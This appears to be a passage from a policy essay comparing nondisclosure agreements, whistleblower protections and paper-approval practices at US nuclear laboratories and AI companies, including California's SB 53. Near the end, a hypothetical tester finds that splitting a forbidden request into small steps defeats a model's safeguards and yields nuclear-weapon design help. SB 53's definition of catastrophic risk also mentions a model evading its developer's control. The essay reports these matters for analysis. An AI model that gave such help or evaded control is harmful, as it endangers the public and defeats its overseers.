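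The most prominent recent resignation involved a more ordinary loss of equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months, over his fears about AI safety. He left with no equity because the company's staff have to stay six months before any vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kokotajlo, by contrast, had stood to lose equity that had already vested. Coxon criticised the industry in a widely read post and in an interview, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

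Less information is public about other companies. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to non-compete terms lasting up to a year. Such terms restrict where people work, not what they say, and California does not enforce them.

### Federal limits on private agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17, which KBR broke, bans impeding reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, even though the agreements let them report. One of the accusations against OpenAI was that it required the same waiver. A fine of that size would mean little to OpenAI, which was worth $80 billion in 2024, but the whistleblowers had asked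 for a separate fine for each agreement.

The rule does not require any particular wording in an agreement, but a company that includes a broad secrecy clause with no exception risks violating it. The rule helps AI staff only if the company has misled investors, because a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is the only federal law that prescribes content for most private employers' confidentiality agreements. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers filing the secret under seal in a lawsuit. Any agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant about confidential information must include a notice of this immunity or refer to a company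 policy that contains it.

Leaving out the notice does not void the agreement, and the immunity still applies. The company only loses the right to recover extra damages and legal fees from that employee under the federal Act. Suppose a court finds that a former engineer deliberately took a trade secret and that the company lost $1 million. The company could recover only the $1 million if it never gave the engineer the notice, but if it did, the court could add up to $2 million in extra damages, plus legal fees. That gives careful companies a reason to include the notice, but it does little for an employee who has never heard of the immunity and stays silent.

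The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers, when they discuss pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. An engineer could more easily use that ruling to defend a complaint about unsafe working hours than a warning that a model might harm the public, which is not obviously about working conditions. In February 2025, the Board's general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling, and the Board can overturn its own decisions, so a signer should check that the ruling still stands.

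The contractor confidentiality ban also applies to any AI company that sells to the federal government.

### California law and SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California restricts private agreements more than federal law does. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars employers from adopting or enforcing a rule that prevents any employee from reporting a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the violation.

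Section 12964.5 of the Government Code limits non-disparagement clauses. An employer may not make employees sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, either as a condition of keeping their job or in a separation agreement. Any clause that does so is unenforceable. A permitted non-disparagement clause must state, in substance, that nothing in it prevents the employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, "such as harassment or discrimination" or other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The section makes an exception for settlements of claims that the employee has already filed.

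The employer must also tell a departing employee that they may consult a lawyer, and allow at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would have met that minimum in a week without a holiday, so the pressure Vox described was not necessarily illegal on that ground. The threat to equity was more open to legal challenge, because California prohibits employers from demanding a release before they pay wages that are due. A former employee could have argued that vested units were wages, although courts have not always treated equity as wages.

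In 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

These companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing either of two things:

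- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the company has broken the Act

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the dangers listed in the Act, such as a model helping someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or a model evading its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows the danger, but does not have to show that anyone has broken another law, which partly fills the gap Lessig described.

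Employees are protected when they report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone at the company with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. This protection does not extend to disclosures to journalists or the public. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees.

The Act requires companies to display a notice of these rights in the workplace at all times or send staff a written notice every year, but it does not require any wording in the employment agreement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. This requirement resembles part of the second principle in the "right to warn" letter, but the company runs the channel itself.

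The Act's main limitation is that it defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly covers a tester who measures whether a model can help build a weapon, but it may not cover an engineer who trains the model and happens to see the results, even though the engineer is just as likely to notice a problem. The definition also does not mention former employees. A company could argue that its duties end when someone leaves. The employee would reply that the company may not "enter into" a prohibited contract, including one signed on the last day.

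| Law | Who can use it | Effect on an agreement | Required wording or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC | The company may not use it to impede the report | None |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone; the notice is for employees, contractors and consultants | No trade secret liability for protected reports | Immunity notice in the agreement, or a reference to a policy containing it |
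| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees except supervisors and managers | Terms that restrict discussion of pay and conditions are unlawful | None in the agreement |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | The company may not enforce rules against reporting legal violations | Workplace notice |
| Government Code 12964.5 | Employees in California | Terms that hide unlawful workplace acts are unenforceable | Set sentence in a non-disparagement clause; notice of the right to a lawyer on departure |
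| SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | The company may not make or enforce terms against protected reports | Permanent workplace notice or yearly written notice |

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The act would protect employees and independent contractors throughout the country, not just safety staff in California. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security failure that might let a foreign entity obtain the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

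Protected disclosures would include those made to federal agencies, Congress and company managers. No employment agreement could waive these rights or keep a dispute out of court by requiring arbitration. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if the department took too long to decide.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until it becomes law, employees outside California have no general federal protection for reporting a danger from AI that breaks no law.

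### Four disclosures under a 2026 agreement

Suppose Pruitt leaves Los Alamos in 2026 and joins a large AI company in San Francisco, where she tests whether new models can help people design nuclear weapons. Her employment agreement has a confidentiality clause with the trade secret notice. Six months later she takes a severance payment she was not otherwise owed. In return she signs a non-disparagement clause that includes the sentence California requires.

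While she is still employed, she learns that managers told investors a safety test was complete when nobody had run it. She also finds that a model gives substantial help with weapon design, and that the company plans to release it anyway. After leaving, she reads the company's published safety report and thinks it is careless.

| Disclosure | Can the company use its agreements to stop her? | Reason |
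|---|---|---|
| False statement to investors, reported to the SEC | No | Rule 21F-17 protects the report |
| Dangerous test results, reported to the California Attorney General before she leaves | No | Her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53 |
| The same test results, given to a journalist | Probably yes | None of these laws gives her a clear right to release confidential test results to the press |
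| Criticism of the published safety report, posted online after she leaves | Probably yes | She agreed to the clause for extra money, and careless work is not necessarily unlawful |

Her background complicates the second disclosure. SF 312 and the Atomic Energy Act still bind her, so she cannot compare the model's answers with Restricted Data to explain why they are dangerous. She could tell the Attorney General that the model failed the company's test, and ask the Department of Energy how to provide the rest of the explanation.

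The fourth disclosure is the least harmful, since every fact in it is already public. But OpenAI's old clause prohibited this kind of speech, and in 2026 the law still gives her little protection for it. If the report were false in a way that violated SB 53, California's required sentence might protect her, but she would have to show that she had reason to believe the conduct was unlawful. Otherwise her best protection is a promise from the company, ideally in the agreement itself, not to enforce the clause against criticism about safety.

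## Comparing laboratory and AI company controls on speech and publication

Researchers at both Los Alamos and AI companies may need approval before they publish papers. At Los Alamos, they can look up who reviews a paper, what reviewers may object to and where to appeal. AI companies publish very little about how they handle these matters, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who resigned or spoke anonymously to reporters.

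### How AI companies approve papers

The best first-hand account comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined, and that he had published only by forcing his papers through, whatever the rules were. He blamed DeepMind's leaders, not the managers he dealt with every day. He thought the leaders shared neither his belief that research on security flaws should be open by default nor his belief that scientific papers should be free of publicity and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

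About a month later, the Financial Times described stricter vetting at DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists. They said the company wanted to protect its lead over competitors, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI that it considered "strategic". Financial Modeling Prep's *DeepMind tightens research publication* (2025) put the delay at six months and mentioned several levels of approval. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* added that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

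These details all come from one newspaper's anonymous sources, though Carlini's signed account supports the general picture. If the details are correct, DeepMind had a much better reason to delay publishing a new training method for six months than to hold back a poor test result. Competitors could copy the method, but they would find little to copy in the test result, which customers and safety researchers would want to see.

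Former OpenAI staff have complained about pressure over topics and conclusions. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on policy, announced his departure in October 2024. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers on his team moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

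In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reported OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

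Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. That arrangement can matter even if nobody orders a change to a paper, because a research team that answers to the executive in charge of public affairs can guess which results will be welcome. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may be accurate, but readers can't tell what it means for jobs if less welcome results stay inside the company. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* says that the team studies layoffs and tries not to overclaim, but it does not explain who approves a finished paper.

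Meta required its Fundamental AI Research laboratory to go through an additional review before publishing, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reported that some staff thought this limited their scientific freedom. In heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson responded that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", which would be true even if Meta had delayed a paper for months.

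As Carlini described it, the principle at Anthropic, which he joined, was the clearest of the four. The company kept its work on model training and product design private but published safety research because it did not think safety should be a competitive advantage. Carlini acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

None of the four companies appears to publish an approval procedure with a named decision-maker, a deadline or an appeal. After a refusal, an author can argue with managers, give up or resign. Carlini could force his papers through review because he was well known and had other offers, but a new employee would be unwise to try it.

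### The two systems side by side

The company column below describes the leading AI companies, whose terms vary.

| | National laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Classified information under SF 312; UCNI, CUI and export-controlled data under other rules; the contractor's own secrets under its agreements | Whatever the contract defines as confidential |
| Restriction on opinion | None in SF 312; possible in a contractor's severance agreement | Varies; some DeepMind contracts in London ban criticism of Google |
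| Duration | Life, unless the government declassifies the information or releases the signer | Set by contract, sometimes life |
| Secrecy of the agreement | None for SF 312, a public form | OpenAI and Anthropic used secret terms and have since dropped them |
| Required whistleblower wording | Two-sentence statement in government agreements; on one inspector general's reading, an exception for reports to investigators in contractors' agreements | Trade secret immunity notice; in California, a sentence in non-disparagement clauses |
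| Penalties | Loss of clearance and job, forfeiture of earnings, damages, prison | Dismissal, damages, sometimes loss of equity; prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
| Who reviews papers | The laboratory's classification office, and headquarters for new questions | Managers, under unpublished rules |
| Grounds for refusal | Classified or otherwise controlled information | No published limit; reported grounds include competition and unfavourable results |
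| Appeal | Two levels at the Department of Energy; an interagency panel for National Security Information; the courts | None that companies have published |
| Outside audit | Inspectors general and GAO | None of publication decisions; evaluators chosen by the company test its models |

The row on opinion matters most to someone who wants to warn the public without revealing secrets. Under SF 312, Pruitt can call the whole nuclear weapons programme a mistake. A DeepMind researcher in London, however, may have promised never to criticise Google, even after leaving, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026), which relayed a Washington Post investigation. Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new employees. Staff with older contracts want the clause removed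 because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure whether they can speak.

They have a good argument, because if Google never intends to enforce the clause, it loses nothing by releasing people from it in writing, as OpenAI did by email in 2024. Some former staff have spoken anyway. *Why I left Google DeepMind* criticises Google's 2026 military contract at length, but omits most of an internal petition because its signatories had been told it was not public.

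The grounds for refusing publication also differ sharply. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. DeepMind's scientists gave the Financial Times similar reasons for the company's decisions to withhold research. A company owes the public less explanation than a government does, because the state can imprison people who reveal its secrets, while a company only declines to release its own work. This argument is weaker for safety research, because users bear the risk if a company hides a flaw in its model.

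The laboratories' penalties are much harsher on paper, but for most people in either system the realistic fear is losing their job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company accused them of violating its protocols for sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

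The three fired safety researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to three of OpenAI's committees and councils. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right.

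James Doyle also lost his job at Los Alamos, but the Department of Energy had to give him a written decision on his first complaint, and anyone can read it and judge its reasons. A private employer has no general duty to issue such a decision.

The laboratories also have auditors they did not choose, such as the inspector general who publicly reported the Los Alamos classification officer's errors. Nobody outside an AI company appears to have similar power to examine its decisions about publishing papers.

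Even outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have had to negotiate over what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to competitors. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

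Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details without seeking to approve the whole report, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's rule is better for readers because they can learn that something is missing.

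### The argument for private-sector terms in government

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, thinks the government should follow the example of private employers. When OPM announced its draft agreement in May 2026, he argued that the government "should not be held to a lower standard" than private employers. The next day, in *A well-functioning organization*, Kupor (2026) called the idea "Organizational Management 101". He argued that every organisation needs candid internal discussion and that the Freedom of Information Act already protects discussions held before a decision.

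Kupor is right that such agreements are common and that officials discuss a draft more frankly when they don't expect their comments to appear in a newspaper. His legal comparison is weaker, because the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records of its internal discussions but does not forbid an employee to reveal them. After *MacLean*, that difference can determine whether a federal whistleblower keeps their job.

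Senators objected in a letter that the draft covered considerably more than statutes have traditionally protected (U.S. Senate, 2026). Public Citizen's *Comments to OPM on Proposed Confidential Information Nondisclosure Agreement (NDA)* called an agreement for all federal employees unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Aim at Press Leaks With NDAs for Federal Workers* reported that the draft preserved disclosures to Congress, inspectors general and other designated officials. Kupor's supporters could cite those exceptions in its defense, but they did not cover lawful disclosures to the press.

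Private practice is also a poor benchmark for government rules because it has changed so much. In April 2024, OpenAI's terms included a lifetime ban on criticism. Two months later, they were much less restrictive because the company had given up its broadest terms under public pressure.

Kupor's proposal would change little for Pruitt's former colleagues at Triad, who already sign their private employer's agreements as well as SF 312. It would change more for a federal chemist at NETL, because a new agreement could cover unclassified memos and draft plans.

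Another nondisclosure agreement would not have prevented the failures at Los Alamos. The people involved had access to classified information and already risked prison for serious breaches. They made mistakes because a bulletin never reached them, or because an officer ignored rules he was supposed to enforce. Another agreement might deter someone from deliberately leaking a draft policy to a reporter, which was Kupor's main concern, but it could just as easily deter an employee from making a lawful report.

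### The argument for the required statement at AI companies

The opposite proposal is for AI companies to put the government's two-sentence whistleblower statement in their own agreements. This would require almost nothing of them, and it might reassure an engineer who thinks a broad secrecy clause forbids going to a regulator.

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before taking confidential information to federal authorities. If it did, including the statement in its 2023 exit agreement would have overridden that requirement for reports to the SEC.

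A whistleblower carve-out would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. No whistleblower statute gave him a general right to do so, and the agreement would still have banned criticism and put his equity at risk.

A company that copied the statement word for word would also send people to the wrong offices. The statement names the Office of Special Counsel, which does not accept reports from private employees, and inspectors general, who are of little use unless the company deals with their agency. A company would do better to name the SEC and the California Attorney General, and to add a promise not to enforce its agreements against safety criticism. Anthropic has made a version of that promise in a policy.

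It is also unclear whom the statement would help. Safety staff in California already have SB 53's protections and a notice about them. Employees elsewhere are more likely to need the information, but they have fewer rights for a statement to preserve. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give them more, so its supporters should seek those rights before seeking the statement.

Government experience also suggests that requiring the statement would not be enough, since many agency agreements lacked it despite a spending ban and an office that takes complaints. If a company adopted the statement voluntarily, nobody would check its less formal agreements, such as the form an engineer accepts before joining a project.

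AI companies would gain more from borrowing the laboratories' rules on contesting a classification, including the 60-day deadline for an answer and the ban on retribution. A company could also adopt the laboratories' rule against withholding information to avoid embarrassment and still refuse to publish trade secrets. If DeepMind had adopted such rules, the scientists whose papers made Gemini look weak could have demanded a reason for any decision to withhold them.

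Doyle's case shows the limit of this proposal too, because he did not get a hearing despite the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment. An AI company would need someone outside the publication team to hear challenges. Otherwise, an author would have to appeal to the same people who had just refused publication.

### An employee who has signed both

More AI staff are likely to have obligations to both a company and the government. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use the company's models for classified work. Google made the deal anyway, and OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused. Staff who need access to the classified work have to sign SF 312.

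Suppose Pruitt is still at her San Francisco company, which sells a model to the Department of Energy for use on a classified network. Her old SF 312 still binds her, and her employment agreement has a confidentiality clause but no ban on criticism. She discovers that the model's safeguards fail if a user splits a forbidden request into small steps, and she gets substantial help with designing a nuclear weapon this way. A manager has told the department that the model passed this test.

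She wants to report the problem and publish a paper about it. Neither agreement covers everything she knows, so she first has to work out which facts each one covers.

| Fact | What governs it | Who may receive a report | Can it go in the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a request defeats the safeguards | Company agreement, limited by SB 53 | California Attorney General, among others | If the company approves |
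| One of the model's answers matches a secret she learned at Los Alamos | SF 312 and the Atomic Energy Act | The department's inspector general, by a secure channel | No |
| The same failure affected a classified project | SF 312 | The same inspector general, by a secure channel | No |
| The manager said the model had passed | Company agreement, limited by the contractor confidentiality ban | The same inspector general, by ordinary email | If the company approves |
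| A secret training method would fix the problem | Company agreement and trade secret law | A government official, in confidence, if she needs it to report a suspected violation of law | If the company approves |
| She thinks the company released the model too early | Neither agreement | Anyone | Yes, but the company may refuse to approve the paper |

Pruitt's manager can read the model's answer, but if he has no clearance, she can't tell him that it is correct, because her confirmation would reveal more than the answer does. She should ask the inspector general for a secure meeting without describing the answer, and leave it out of everything she sends to the company or the Attorney General.

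The manager's statement is easier to report. The company is a federal contractor, so it cannot legally use its confidentiality clause to stop her from telling the inspector general about possible fraud. Section 6242 may also protect her classified report if she works on the department's defence activities and gets the inspector general's guidance first.

None of this lets her send the test results to an outside safety organisation, even one staffed by experts. SB 53 does not list such organisations as recipients, and OpenAI's October firings show that a company may fire an employee accused of sharing information with one.

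If she keeps the nuclear examples in the paper, she needs permission from both the department and the company, because the company can't authorise her to publish Restricted Data and the department can't release her from her employment agreement. The department should review the draft before the company does, since the company's reviewers may have no clearance and she could breach SF 312 just by giving it to them. But the draft also contains the company's secrets, so before sending it to the department she should ask the company to let her submit a paper on a nuclear subject, without describing anything classified.

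Suppose headquarters receives the draft on 1 March and takes the full 90 days, until 30 May, to decide that it is unclassified. If the company imposes a six-month delay like the one at DeepMind and counts it from 1 March, she can publish on 1 September. If the company starts counting only after the department's decision, she has to wait until 30 November.

She could avoid most of this by demonstrating the same weakness on a subject with no connection to nuclear weapons, such as picking locks. If nothing else in the paper involved a classified subject area, only the company would have to approve it. If the company refused because the result made its model look bad, she would probably have no appeal. She could still make her report, which doesn't need the company's approval.
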